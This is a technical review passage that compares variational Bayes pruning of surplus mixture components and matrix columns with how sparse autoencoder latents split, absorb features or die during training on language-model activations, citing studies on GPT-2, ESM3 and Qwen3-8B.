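When a mixture of ten components is fitted to data from three, with m = 2 and α = 0.5, the seven surplus components add 7 × 0.5 = 3.5 to the coefficient and the three real ones add (6 + 3 − 1)/2 = 4, for a total of 7.5. BIC's coefficient is 14.5. For a strongly identifiable family, the exact posterior's coefficient would be 5.75, so the mean-field approximation achieves most, but not all, of the reduction from BIC's value.

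The key step in the proof shows that the variational solution must approach the true density. The solution then has to keep at least K\* components with substantial weight, which rules out the low-penalty single-component solution behind the old lower bound.

The theorem assumes that the data come from a mixture with K\* components and that the analyst knows some upper limit on K\*. The components must belong to a well-behaved exponential family with parameters in a bounded region, and their prior must be smooth and positive there. Two mixtures with nearly the same density must also have nearly the same weights and parameters, in a sense that allows for merged and empty components. This is weaker than the strong identifiability that Rousseau and Mengersen needed, and it covers normal distributions with unknown mean and variance. (Wang and Yang's worked example for m = 1 prints the threshold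 as 1/2, apparently a slip, since their general formula gives 1.)

They also show that when α is below the threshold and the fitted mixture's log-likelihood exceeds the true distribution's by at most a multiple of log log n, the total surplus weight is at most about 1/n times a power of log n. The parameters of the K\* remaining components then converge at the usual rate of n^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors. When α is above the threshold, no component empties.

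Their simulations fitted five components to data from two equally weighted normals in five dimensions, so the threshold was 3. The table gives the component weights in descending order, averaged over 100 data sets of 10,000 points each.

| α | Largest | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.504 | 0.496 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| 1 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
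| 3 | 0.461 | 0.384 | 0.109 | 0.039 | 0.006 |
| 5 | 0.392 | 0.261 | 0.171 | 0.115 | 0.061 |

A component with no data would have an expected weight of α/(n + Kα), which is 0.00005 for α = 0.5. The surplus components in the top row therefore hold only about a hundredth of a data point each. In an exact posterior, each could hold around √n points, or 100 here. The variational approximation is cruder than the exact posterior, but it makes the components in use easier to count.

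### Counting survivors or comparing bounds

Analysts use variational Bayes to choose the number of components, K, either by fitting one mixture with a deliberately large K and counting the components that remain, or by fitting a mixture for each candidate K and picking the K with the highest ELBO.

Counting the surviving components requires α below the threshold and usually a cutoff below which a component is treated as removed. In *A Variational Approximations-DIC Rubric for Parameter Estimation and Mixture Model Selection*, Subedi and McNicholas (2013) start with more components than they expect to need and delete any whose count falls to two observations or fewer. In *Inference in the Gaussian mixture model* (Winn, 2004), a tutorial for variational inference software, nine of twenty components survive.

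Wang and Yang proved that, for any positive α, the K with the highest ELBO equals K\* with probability tending to one as the sample grows. The choice of α still matters in small samples. They simulated three overlapping normals in the plane, two with weights of only 0.075, and found that α between 0.5 and 1 gave the most accurate choices of K. Both very small and very large values led to too few components. At α = 0.01, each additional component that holds data lowers the ELBO by about log(1/α), or 4.6, on top of the usual penalty, so a small but real component may not improve the fit enough to offset the reduction.

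BIC needs more data than the ELBO to find the right number of components. With five components in ten dimensions and 100 points, BIC found it in 33% of runs, while the ELBO did so in more than 65% at every α tested.

Attias also compared the bound across different numbers of components, even though the algorithm deletes any component left with one point or less. For 600 points from three normal distributions, the bound peaked at three components. For 800 points along a noisy spiral, which has no correct number of components, it peaked at eleven. A clear peak therefore doesn't show that the data consist of that many groups.

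Wang and Yang's gene-expression data show the same thing less obviously. The full set had 26,794 cells of five known types, each cell summarised by three numbers. Selecting by the ELBO gave ten components, and selecting by BIC gave eight. With different filtering, more genes and five numbers per cell, the counts were 15 and 14 respectively. Some of the extra components may be real subtypes, but the count depends on how the analyst prepares the data.

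A weaker guarantee may be more useful in such cases. Chérief-Abdellatif and Alquier (2018), in *Consistency of Variational Bayes Inference for Estimation and Model Selection in Mixtures*, show that choosing K by the ELBO gives an accurate density estimate, whether or not K is "right". Their results are for tempered posteriors, which raise the likelihood to a power below one so that the data count for less. They recommend tempering partly because the ordinary posterior can fail badly when the model is misspecified.

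### Components that die too early

These theorems describe the best possible q, but the algorithm may stop at a local optimum. The updates make this likely, because a component that has lost its points can hardly get them back. With 1,000 points and α = 0.1, an empty component regains a point only if it fits that point about 30 million times better than the main component does. With α = 1, the factor is about 1,800. A small α therefore makes pruning stronger but harder to reverse, and a real component that starts in a bad position can disappear permanently.

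Winn warns that the software starts from random values and may get caught in a local optimum. Wang and Yang first ran EM with every number of components from 1 to K, then started the variational algorithm from each result and kept the run with the highest ELBO. When the covariances were unknown and α was at or above the threshold, their results still differed from the theory, and they suspect that the algorithm got stuck in a local optimum.

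*Unsupervised Learning of Gaussian Mixtures Based on Variational Component Splitting* (Constantinopoulos and Likas, 2007) instead builds the mixture up by splitting one component in two and updating only that pair. Either both halves survive or one empties, so each decision about a surplus component is local.

### Pruning that the exact posterior would not do

Even the best mean-field solution can prune too much. When α lies between the two thresholds, m/2 and (m+1)/2, the exact posterior for a strongly identifiable family keeps two merged components, but the mean-field approximation empties one. With m = 1, this happens at α = 0.75. The component is then empty because of the approximation, since a full Bayesian analysis of the same data with the same prior would have kept it in use.

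David MacKay warned about this in 2001, in a note on symmetry-breaking and pruning in variational methods. *Technical Report for Biases in Variational Learning* illustrates the cause with two yes-or-no variables. Each is "yes" half the time, and the two disagree with probability Δ. A factorised q can't represent "both yes or both no", so it concentrates on one of the two once Δ falls below about 0.12. At Δ = 0.05, q gives "yes" a probability of either 92% or 8%, the same for both variables, when the true probability is 50%.

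Duplicate components have a similar symmetry, since either could account for the data, and the approximation tends to settle on one. *Structural learning and local minima* explains that when the data barely determine a parameter, its posterior stays close to the prior, and a factorised approximation then often prunes the corresponding connection automatically.

### Pruning the columns of a matrix

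Matrix factorisation is closer to a sparse autoencoder than a mixture is, because both represent each data point as a sum of several directions. It approximates a data matrix by a product BAᵀ, where each column of A is a direction and the matching column of B gives the amount of that direction in each data point. Principal component analysis (PCA) is a special case. Variational Bayes can prune surplus columns here too, and the smallest example can be solved by hand.

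Suppose we observe one number, y = ab + noise, where the noise has standard deviation σ and the priors on a and b are very broad. If q treats a and b as independent, the best approximation estimates their product as

$$\widehat{ab}=\begin{cases}y\,(1-\sigma^2/y^2), & |y|>\sigma,\\ 0, & |y|\le\sigma.\end{cases}$$

Least squares would return y. With normal priors centred on zero, the exact posterior mean of ab is zero only when y is zero, so the sharp cutoff comes from the factorised approximation.

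Shinichi Nakajima and colleagues solved the problem for whole matrices, where the approximation separately shrinks or removes each singular value, a measure of how much of the data lies along one principal direction. For a large M × M matrix with broad, fixed priors, it removes singular values below σ√M. Pure noise produces singular values of up to about 2σ√M, so the approximation keeps some directions that contain only noise.

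Automatic relevance determination raises the cutoff. It gives each column its own prior variance and estimates that variance from the data, so a column that explains little gets a tighter prior, which shrinks it further. The best mean-field solution then keeps a singular value only if it exceeds about 2.22σ√M, just above the largest singular value that noise can produce. Variational PCA uses this cutoff to choose the number of dimensions, and here the approximation's tendency to over-prune helps.

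However, the number of surviving columns can't exceed the number of dimensions. If a 512-neuron layer represented 2,000 features in superposition, variational PCA could keep at most 512 columns. It finds the dimension of the space that the features span, but with normal priors it can't distinguish one set of directions spanning that space from another.

Priors with heavier tails can distinguish such sets. Attias used one to separate five speech and music signals mixed into eleven recordings, and the bound was highest for five sources, the correct number. Attias compared bounds for different numbers of sources instead of pruning columns. There were also fewer sources than recordings, whereas sparse autoencoders are meant for layers with more features than neurons.

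## What the sparse autoencoder's loss charges for an extra latent

In variational Bayes, each mixture component with data assigned to it adds a penalty to the ELBO that grows with log n, so a component that only slightly improves the fit to a few points isn't worth keeping.

The SAE loss is an average over inputs, with no term for the number of latents that ever fire. A latent that fires on one input in a million still lowers the average if it lowers the loss on that input. Removing a latent that never fires leaves the loss unchanged. An optimal SAE can therefore have idle latents only if using them could not lower the loss.

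### Copies and combinations

An extra latent can copy the direction of an existing one. If the existing latent had the value a on some input, the reconstruction stays the same as long as the two latents' values add up to a. They can split the value equally on every input, or one can fire on some inputs and the other on the rest.

An extra latent can also combine two others. If the directions of two features are perpendicular unit vectors p and q, two latents can reconstruct the input p + q with a value of 1 each. A single latent pointing midway between p and q can reconstruct it alone with a value of √2, the length of p + q.

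| Penalty on each input | One latent | Two copies sharing equally | Two copies taking turns | p + q from two latents | p + q from one aligned latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 (sum of values) | a | a/2 + a/2 = a | a | 2 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |
| Sum of squares | a² | a²/2 | a² | 2 | 2 |
| L0 (number active) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Duplicating a latent does not change the L1 penalty, however the copies divide its activation. Merged mixture components can likewise divide their weight in any way without changing the fit, but Bayesian inference still favours some divisions over others, whereas the L1 loss does not. A squared penalty would encourage duplication, because a hundred copies could share a feature equally and incur a hundredth of the penalty. With TopK, two copies that fire together use two of the k places, but copies that fire on different inputs use only one at a time. None of the three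 methods favours a single latent over two that fire on different inputs.

Under both L1 and L0, one latent for a combination of features incurs a smaller penalty than separate latents for each feature. If k features at right angles occur together at equal strength, the L1 penalty is k times that strength with separate latents, but √k times that strength with one latent for the whole combination. With TopK, the combined latent frees a place for another feature. If TopK allows two active latents and the input contains features p, q and r, separate latents must leave one feature out, whereas a latent for p + q leaves room for r.

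Suppose p and q are each present half the time, independently, so the possible inputs are 0, p, q and p + q. With two latents, the average L1 penalty is 1 (before multiplying by the coefficient c) and the average L0 is 1. Adding a third latent for the combination, with the first two firing only when their feature is alone, lowers the average L1 penalty to 0.85 and the average L0 to 0.75. The reconstruction is exact in both cases, and an ordinary ReLU encoder can produce either set of activations. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) uses the same example to show that splitting always lowers L0 but doesn't always shorten the total description of the data.

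A penalty can discourage copies that take turns only if it is calculated across several inputs together. In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that L1 and TopK both favour combined latents when the reconstruction is equally good, and propose adding such a penalty. For each latent, they square its values, add them up over a batch of inputs and take the square root. A latent with the value 1 on 100 inputs then has a penalty of 10, while two copies that are each active on half of those inputs have a penalty of √50 each, or 14.1 together. If both copies are instead active on every input with the value 0.5, their total penalty is still 10, so this penalty doesn't rule out duplicates.

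Jin and colleagues apply the penalty only between each latent and its nearest neighbour in direction, because penalizing arbitrary pairs would force unrelated features to merge. Their guarantee against splitting and absorption also depends on how strong the shared feature is relative to what distinguishes the two latents. In an SAE with 65,536 latents, the condition held for 88.1% of the pairs they checked.

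### Combinations compete with rare features

In a narrow dictionary, a latent used for a combination of features isn't available for anything else. *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* (Till, 2024) describes an SAE with three latents and three features to find, two common and one rare. The SAE may use one latent for the first common feature alone, one for the second alone and one for both together, and never represent the rare feature.

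The loss determines when a latent goes to a combination of two common features instead of a rare feature. Suppose the features are at right angles and have strength 1 when present. After accounting for the L1 penalty, which makes the best latent values slightly too small, a latent for the combination reduces the loss by (2 − √2)c − c²/4 on each input that contains both common features. A latent for the rare feature reduces it by (1 − c/2)² on each input that contains that feature. At c = 0.1, the combination gets the latent if it occurs more than 16 times as often as the rare feature. At c = 0.5, the threshold is about 2.4 times.

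So, as Till points out, even a dictionary with exactly as many latents as features may not find them all. A wider dictionary has room for the rare feature, but also for more combinations, including separate latents for the same two features in different proportions. Lowering c weakens the incentive to learn combinations, but also the sparsity pressure that the SAE relies on to separate features at all.

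A sparse autoencoder can combine two features without an extra latent if one occurs only with the other. Every labrador is a dog, so "dog" is the parent feature and "labrador" the child. Let p be the direction for "dog" and q the direction that distinguishes labradors from other dogs. A labrador input is then p + q, and its L1 penalty is 2 if the dog and labrador latents both fire. If the labrador latent points along (p + q)/√2 instead, it can reconstruct the input alone with a penalty of √2, while the dog latent stays off. The dictionary still has two latents, but the dog latent now fires only for dogs that aren't labradors.

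Chanin and colleagues named this effect feature absorption in *A Is for Absorption* (2024). In their standard example, a latent for words starting with S fails to fire on "short" because a latent specific to that word represents the starting S instead. They found that changing an SAE's width or sparsity doesn't solve the problem, which they attribute to optimizing for sparsity when features occur together.

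### Why parents and children can't coexist

Dorrell turns this into a condition that any optimal dictionary must satisfy. The analysis uses the L1 loss but leaves out the encoder, so the latent values on each input can be whatever minimises the loss. It makes no assumption about how the data were generated.

Let d be the parent latent and e the child, with an angle θ between their directions. If the child's direction tilts slightly towards the parent's, each unit of the child's value also supplies a small amount ε of the parent's direction. On inputs where both fire, the parent's value can then fall by ε for each unit of the child's value without changing the reconstruction. The child's value has to rise by a fraction ε cos θ, because its direction must keep length one. The penalty therefore falls by ε(1 − cos θ) per unit of the child's value, an amount that is positive unless the two directions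 are identical.

The tilt causes trouble only on inputs where the child fires alone. There it adds an unwanted bit of the parent's direction, which the parent latent can't cancel because its value can't go below zero. The remedy is to shift the decoder's bias and raise the parent's value on every input to compensate, which adds to the penalty everywhere. The two latents are stable against this change if the saving is no larger than the cost:

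$$(1-\cos\theta)\,\bar z_e\;\le\;\max_{\text{inputs with }z_d=0} z_e .$$

Here z̄_e is the child's average value over all inputs. If the child never fires without the parent, the right-hand side is zero, so the inequality holds only if the two directions are the same. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain a parent and a true child as separate latents that fire together.

This inequality is the two-latent case of Dorrell's condition, for latents that are sometimes off at the same time. The full condition requires the negated cosines between one latent's direction and all the others to lie in the smallest convex shape containing the rescaled latent values seen while that latent is off (their convex hull). Features that fire independently easily satisfy this condition. So do mutually exclusive categories, such as "mammal" and "fish", if their directions are at right angles and some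 inputs belong to no category.

Splitting and absorption both turn a hierarchy into mutually exclusive categories. Splitting replaces "dog" with one latent for each breed, and absorption keeps a latent for the dogs that no other latent covers. Dorrell therefore treats absorption as splitting with a leftover category. The "dog" latent is also distorted when "labrador" has no latent of its own, because an optimal "dog" latent then has to include some of the labrador direction, even if the two directions are at right angles.

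### A test on GPT-2

Dorrell checked the condition on an SAE with 24,576 latents, trained on one layer of GPT-2 small. About 3,700 latents fired on more than 0.5% of a sample of 65,024 tokens, and none of the 14 million ordered pairs among them broke the two-latent condition. Lowering the cutoff to 0.2% gave 77 million pairs, and none of those broke it either. Dorrell also tested the 25 latents closest to failing against sets of up to 100 others, and all passed.

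Real violations appear when the data change. When Dorrell applied the same SAE, trained on layer 8, to layer 4 activations, 146 pairs failed, all of them strict hierarchies. Some pairs also failed on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. One latent that responds to French loanwords in English text fired so widely on French Wikipedia that it was active whenever a particular grammar latent was.

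However, the two-latent condition is easy to pass. Suppose a child latent fires on 1% of tokens with a value of 1. Its average value is 0.01, so the left-hand side of the inequality is at most 0.02. If the child fires without its parent on even one token, the right-hand side is 1. In this sample, a pair could pass even if the child fired with its parent on hundreds of tokens and without it on just one. The result agrees with the prediction that strict hierarchies disappear, at least among the more common latents, but it doesn't show that the SAE had reached an optimum.

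### When splitting stops

Replacing a combination of latents with a single latent lowers the loss on every input where latents with different directions fire. With enough latents, an ideal dictionary would make this replacement for every such input, using a latent that points straight at it. Dorrell describes this ideal dictionary in terms of rays, half-lines starting from the decoder's bias. Inputs on the same ray differ only in their distance from the bias, so one latent can reconstruct all of them.

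There is a simple test for whether another latent would help. Suppose the current dictionary leaves a residual of length r on some input, and we add a latent that fires only there and points along the residual. Its best value is r − c/2, and it lowers the loss on that input by (r − c/2)². If r is c/2 or less, the penalty outweighs the improvement. A solution that is already locally optimal therefore gains nothing from extra latents if

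$$\|x-\hat x\|\le \frac c2\qquad\text{for every input }x.$$

Dorrell writes this threshold as λ, the strength of the sparsity penalty, which is unrelated to the learning coefficient. A solution that passes is the best possible at any width. The proof pads the dictionary with idle latents until it has at least N(N + 1)/2 latents for N inputs. At that size the problem has a convex form, in which every local optimum is global.

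The rule can hold only if all the latents active on an input have the same direction. At an optimum, each active latent leaves a residual of exactly c/2 along its own direction, because raising its value further would add more to the penalty than it removed from the error. Two active latents at right angles therefore leave a residual of at least √2 · c/2, which is more than the rule allows. An SAE that meets this condition assigns each input to a single direction, much as a mixture assigns each data point to a single component, and no longer describes inputs as sums of features.

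Trained SAEs are far from this point. For the GPT-2 SAE, Dorrell calculates that c/2 corresponds to about 2.3 on a typical token. The residuals have a standard deviation of about 3 along their largest directions alone, so their overall length often exceeds this threshold. An ideal dictionary with more than 24,576 latents would still reach a lower loss.

### When the optimum has idle latents

Dorrell answers in the abstract of the conference version that larger SAEs can stop splitting. An SAE needs as many latents as it takes rays to pass through every input further than c/2 from the bias. Inputs closer than that don't need a latent. If the dictionary is wider than this, the remaining latents can stay idle without increasing the loss.

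Dorrell shows this with cross-shaped two-dimensional data. The best bias is at the centre, so the data lie on four rays. In a trained dictionary of 30 latents, only four were active. When the data are single numbers, there are at most two rays, one in each direction. For small c, one latent is enough if the number takes its minimum value more than half the time, because the best bias is then at that minimum. Otherwise the optimum uses two latents with opposite directions.

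These optima allow idle latents but don't require them. Copies of a latent add nothing to the loss, so all 30 latents could have shared the four rays at exactly the same loss. In a similar run on single numbers, two of ten latents were active, and Dorrell remarks that the optimisation "somehow" selected this solution from many equally good ones. The loss therefore doesn't explain why the number of active latents came out right. In a mixture with a small α, by contrast, the posterior itself favours the solution in which the surplus components are emptied.

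The number of rays equals the number of features only in special cases. In *On the Theoretical Understanding of Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders and Beyond*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study one such case, where features are so rare that practically no input contains two, so each feature has its own ray. They prove that if the SAE has at least as many latents as there are features, one optimal solution gives each feature its own latent and sets the rest to zero. They also prove that this solution is unique only when there are exactly as many latents as features. Their loss has no sparsity penalty, and two scaled copies of a ReLU latent can replace the original without changing the output, so a wider SAE has other optima with fewer idle latents.

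The features would have to be extremely rare. With 1,000 independent features, each present in one input in a thousand, 42% of the inputs that contain any feature contain at least two. Most SAEs for language models have many latents active at once, so combinations are normal.

Data with a definite number of groups can also have an unlimited number of rays. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) considers points drawn equally often from two normal distributions in 100 dimensions, with means at distance 2 from the origin in opposite directions. Ideally, an SAE would learn two latents, one per group. An SAE with only two latents found roughly this solution when the L1 coefficient was between 1 and 3. But in a comparison that assumed unlimited data, a construction with 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the ideal pair at every L1 coefficient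 considered.

The stopping rule explains this result. The noise moves each point about 10 units from its group's mean, and two latents leave nearly all of that distance in the residual. A latent fires only when the input extends further than c/2 along its direction. That extent averages about 2 here, so c/2 must be well below 10 for the latents to fire at all. Most residuals therefore exceed c/2, and extra latents keep lowering the loss.

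A Bayesian mixture of normals with the correct variance behaves differently on the same data. Each component has 100 parameters, so the exact posterior empties the surplus components for any α below 50. The mixture's noise model already accounts for the spread within a group, whereas the SAE loss counts that spread as error, which more latents can always reduce.

### What the encoder rules out

Real SAEs can't reach all of these optima, because a single layer of weights computes the latent values. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each type of encoder restricts where a latent can fire. A ReLU latent fires on every input on one side of a flat boundary. The region where a TopK latent fires depends on the other latents and can have a more complicated shape.

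This makes one latent per ray hard to achieve in practice. A comment on Till's post points out that a latent meant for one direction would also fire on nearby directions, unless all inputs had the same length. A flat boundary can separate a single point on a sphere from the rest, but not a point that lies among others. Splitting in a real SAE may therefore stop well before the ideal dictionary's would. Dorrell's conditions are necessary for a dictionary to be optimal, but not sufficient.

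The encoder can also leave latents unused when using them would lower the loss. *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two features, two latents and TopK with k = 1. If the first latent responds more strongly than the second to both features, it fires every time and its direction settles on a weighted average of the two features. The second latent never fires. Small changes to the weights don't lower the loss, so gradient descent can't leave this solution. The dead latent isn't surplus, because giving each feature its own latent would reconstruct both exactly.

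## Why latents die in training

The number of dead latents in a trained SAE measures surplus width only if those latents died because they were unnecessary. An optimal SAE can have idle latents, but training also stops updating any latent that stops firing, even if it could have lowered the loss. Most of the evidence suggests that this lack of updates is the cause.

### How a latent gets stuck

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. Let w_j be latent j's row of encoder weights and u_j its pre-activation, the value the encoder computes before applying the ReLU. On a single input, the derivatives for the latent's encoder weights and direction are

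$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j}\,\mathbf 1[u_j>0]\,(x-b_d),\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial d_j}=-2z_j\,(x-\hat x).$$

If u_j is negative, the indicator 1[u_j > 0] and the latent's value z_j are both zero, so both derivatives are zero. The latent's encoder bias gets no gradient either. If u_j is negative on every input in the data, the latent's weights stop changing.

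A dead latent may still be able to lower the loss substantially. Suppose the SAE leaves a residual of length 5 on some input and the L1 coefficient is 1. A latent pointing along that residual would lower the loss on that input by (5 − ½)², or about 20. The gradient is still zero, because it describes only the effect of tiny changes, and the latent stays off after a tiny change.

With TopK, a latent can also stay inactive despite a positive pre-activation, if k other latents have larger ones on every input. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, call the two cases dead-by-ReLU and dead-by-TopK. In both, the latent can recover only if something else changes. The decoder bias b_d, which all latents share, can shift until u_j becomes positive on some input, or the competing latents' pre-activations can shrink.

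An empty mixture component isn't stuck in this way. With a small α the exact posterior favours leaving it empty, but a sampler that explores the posterior properly will sometimes refill the component and then empty it again, wherever it started. (Variational Bayes is somewhere in between, since its updates can also trap a useful component.)

### The revival test

To find out why a latent died, we can restart it with weights that make it fire, continue training, and compare the loss with that of a copy trained for just as long without the restart. If the restarted model's loss falls below the copy's and stays there, the latent was stuck; otherwise, it was surplus at that width.

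The comparison should use either the same L0 or the full loss, including the penalty. It should also use held-out data, because a revived latent could just memorise a few training inputs. The experimenter must also confirm that the latent is active again.

A lower loss wouldn't show that the revived latent matches a feature, because a latent for a combination of features can also lower the loss. The test only establishes whether the SAE could have used the latent.

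Researchers have mostly revived latents to get better SAEs, but their experiments also serve as rough versions of this test. Bricken and colleagues used resampling, which periodically gives dead latents new weights pointing towards inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly. Later work mostly changed the starting weights or added a term to the loss.

### Dead latents in large SAEs

*Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. The paper counted a latent as dead if it hadn't fired in 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words). It also cites an SAE that Anthropic trained on its Claude 3 Sonnet model in 2024, in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive.

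Two changes prevented most of the deaths. The first was to start the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent initially responds most to inputs along its own decoder direction. The second was an auxiliary loss, often called AuxK, which uses the dead latents with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, to reconstruct the SAE's reconstruction error. Training adds the error of this second reconstruction to the main loss with a small weight, typically 1/32. This gives some of the dead latents a gradient towards reconstructing the part of the input that the live latents don't.

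With both changes, only 7% of the latents were dead in a 16-million-latent SAE trained on GPT-4. Gao and colleagues also report that leaving latents dead made reconstruction substantially worse. If the dead latents had been surplus, losing them would have done no harm.

The 16-million-latent SAE had about 15 million live latents, more than the Anthropic SAE, which was twice as wide. The two were trained on different language models, which limits the comparison, but either count of live latents is hard to interpret as the number of features in the model.

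Some latents that count as dead may only fire rarely. If a feature appears on average once in 10 million tokens, a latent that detects it perfectly has a 37% chance of not firing in any given 10 million tokens. Such a latent is neither surplus nor stuck, and it would fire in a large enough sample.

### Latents that start dead

Simon and colleagues give the clearest account of a cause of latent death. They trained TopK SAEs with the same settings on models of language, images, proteins and genomes. Almost no latents died on GPT-2, while 72% died on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. Within ESM3, a protein model, the share of latents that died ranged from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones.

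The difference arose because, in layers with many deaths, a few activation dimensions had large values that hardly varied between inputs. Suppose one dimension is always about 1,000 and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A latent whose weight on the large dimension is 0.01 gets about +10 from it on every input, and a latent whose weight is −0.01 gets about −10. The first will nearly always fire and the second never will, almost regardless of the other dimensions.

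More generally, if μ is the average activation and the biases start at zero, the pre-activation is

$$u_j=w_j\cdot\mu+w_j\cdot(x-\mu).$$

The first term is a constant shift and only the second depends on the input. Simon and colleagues measure the imbalance by γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, where σ holds the standard deviation of each dimension. With random starting weights, the shifts vary across latents about γ times as much as the second term varies across inputs. Over 100,000 inputs, the second term reaches at most about 4.26 of its standard deviations, so a latent never fires if its shift is more negative than that. The probability is

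$$P(\text{dead by ReLU})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{4.26}{\gamma}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. At γ = 1 practically no latents start dead, and at γ = 8 about 30% do. The share approaches 50% as γ grows, because half the latents point away from the mean. TopK is harsher. When γ is large, the same k latents win on almost every input. With k = 64 and 8,192 latents, a similar formula gives 97% starting dead at γ = 8.

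These formulas don't include the number of features. Across 454 model-layer combinations, γ still predicted the order of the initial death rates well, with rank correlations of 0.82 for dead-by-ReLU and 0.89 for dead-by-TopK. The formula overestimates deaths for some layers because real activations have more extreme values than a normal distribution, and these occasionally activate a latent that would otherwise be dead.

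Training can revive dead latents, but slowly. In Simon and colleagues' experiments on artificial data with γ = 20, latents that had lost the TopK competition revived within about 200,000 steps, as the winners shrank. Latents with permanently negative pre-activations revived only as the decoder bias moved towards the mean, and they stayed dead when the researchers froze the bias. At γ of 30 or more, the bias had moved only 50–70% of the way to the mean after two million steps, and 75–90% of latents were still dead.

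The auxiliary loss doesn't solve this, because it applies the ReLU before using the dead latents, so a latent with a negative pre-activation on every input still gets no gradient. It does stop other latents from falling below zero while the winners shrink.

The remedy is to start the decoder bias at the centre of the activations. This comes close to a revival test, because it changes only the starting point and not the loss or the set of possible SAEs. On artificial data with γ = 40, it kept nearly all latents alive and cut the reconstruction error tenfold. Most latents therefore died in the ordinary run even though a far better solution existed at the same width.

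On a middle layer of ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead at the end of an ordinary run, about 25% with the auxiliary loss, and almost none with the centred start. Simon and colleagues also counted how many of 187 known biological concepts had a latent that detected them well:

| Width | Ordinary start | Centred start |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

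The narrowest centred SAE found more concepts than an ordinary one four times as wide. But having fewer dead latents doesn't always mean finding more concepts. Another way of rescaling the activations cut the share of dead latents on ESM3 to about 20%, but the SAE found fewer concepts than with the ordinary start.

Centring failed on Evo1, a model of genomes, where about 58% of latents were still dead after training. Four of the 4,096 principal directions held 99% of the variance, so latents pointing elsewhere rarely reached the top k. Rescaling all directions to equal variance reduced the share of dead latents to zero. But rescaling also changes the loss, because errors in directions that had barely affected it now count as much as any others. Evo1's dead latents may therefore have been nearly surplus under the original loss.

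### Competition between latents

Latents can also die in large numbers even when the decoder bias starts in the right place. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) trained SAEs on Qwen3-8B, an open language model, with the decoder bias starting at the median activation. They used BatchTopK, which keeps the largest values across a batch of inputs, so some inputs can have more active latents than others. When they tripled the width at the same L0, the share of dead latents rose from 77.4% to 89.4%, so the number of live latents grew by only about 41%.

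One proposed explanation for dead latents is the way an SAE scores its inputs. A standard encoder's score is proportional to the length of the activation vector times the cosine of its angle to the latent's weights. Long vectors therefore get high scores even from poorly aligned latents, and latents that respond to length crowd out the rest. The language model rescales the vector before it enters each later layer, so length matters much less than direction there.

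Naihin and Stambler replaced the score with

$$e^{b_j}\,\|x\|^{a_j}\cos(x,w_j)$$

plus the usual encoder bias, with x measured from the decoder bias. Training chooses a_j and b_j for each latent. An exponent of 1 gives the standard score, apart from a scaling factor, and an exponent of 0 ignores length. In the main run the exponents averaged about 0.08, and none exceeded 0.5. The table compares SAEs with 16,384 latents, trained on 50 million tokens without the auxiliary loss.

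| Layer of Qwen3-8B | Dead, standard score | Dead, cosine score | Gain in variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 61.0% | 41.1% | 3.5% |
| 18 | 82.8% | 72.4% | 1.6% |
| 27 | 78.3% | 28.1% | 7.6% |

On Gemma-2-2B, a smaller open model, the standard score left 54–69% of latents dead, while the cosine score left at most 0.1%. Reconstruction improved there too, but since the cosine score changes the encoder, part of the gain could come from a better encoder rather than from the extra live latents.

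One of their failed designs, which gave every latent its own freely learned exponent, provides cleaner evidence. In that design, 83.4% of 65,536 latents died at layer 27, even with the auxiliary loss. Some latents happened to fire more often early on, and their exponents grew. This raised the score needed to enter the top k, so other latents stopped firing and received no gradient. About 43,000 latents died within 500 training steps.

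Naihin and Stambler then wrote each exponent as a shared value plus an individual offset, so that all the exponents moved together early in training. This second design had only 0.4% dead latents and explained 77% of the variance, compared with 72% for the first. The two designs can represent exactly the same SAEs, so their best possible loss is the same, and the first design's deaths were therefore due to the path that training took.

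The auxiliary loss also reduced the standard encoder's share of dead latents to about zero. At layer 18, an SAE trained on 500 million tokens kept nearly all of its 65,536 latents alive. The narrower SAE in the table, trained on a tenth of the data without the auxiliary loss, had about 2,800 live latents at the same layer.

The layer may still have fewer than 65,000 features. Of the live latents in the wide standard SAE, 55,789 had no close counterpart in the cosine SAE and fired mostly on unusually long vectors. They added almost nothing when Naihin and Stambler used the SAE's latents to detect topics, languages and other known properties of text. The auxiliary loss can keep latents alive without making them useful for interpretation, so the number of live latents can be higher than the number of features as well as lower.

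### The case for unneeded capacity

The best evidence on the other side is the width comparison in *ELROND*. *ELROND* trained SAEs with k = 32 on 50,000 gradients, all for the concept "monster". The last column below is the number of gradients on which each latent would fire if all fired equally often.

| Width | Latents used at least once | Share used | Gradients per latent if use were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
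| 2,048 | 1,497 | 73.1% | 781 |
| 4,096 | 2,228 | 54.4% | 391 |
| 8,192 | 3,151 | 38.5% | 195 |
| 16,384 | 4,488 | 27.4% | 98 |
| 32,768 | 6,523 | 19.9% | 49 |
| 65,536 | 9,228 | 14.1% | 24 |

The width grew 32-fold, but the number of latents in use grew only about sixfold. The paper's claim that the extra capacity was mostly wasted is plausible for a single concept. The widest dictionary also had more latents than there were gradients. One latent per gradient would be enough for perfect reconstruction, so at least 15,536 of its latents were surplus for this data set.

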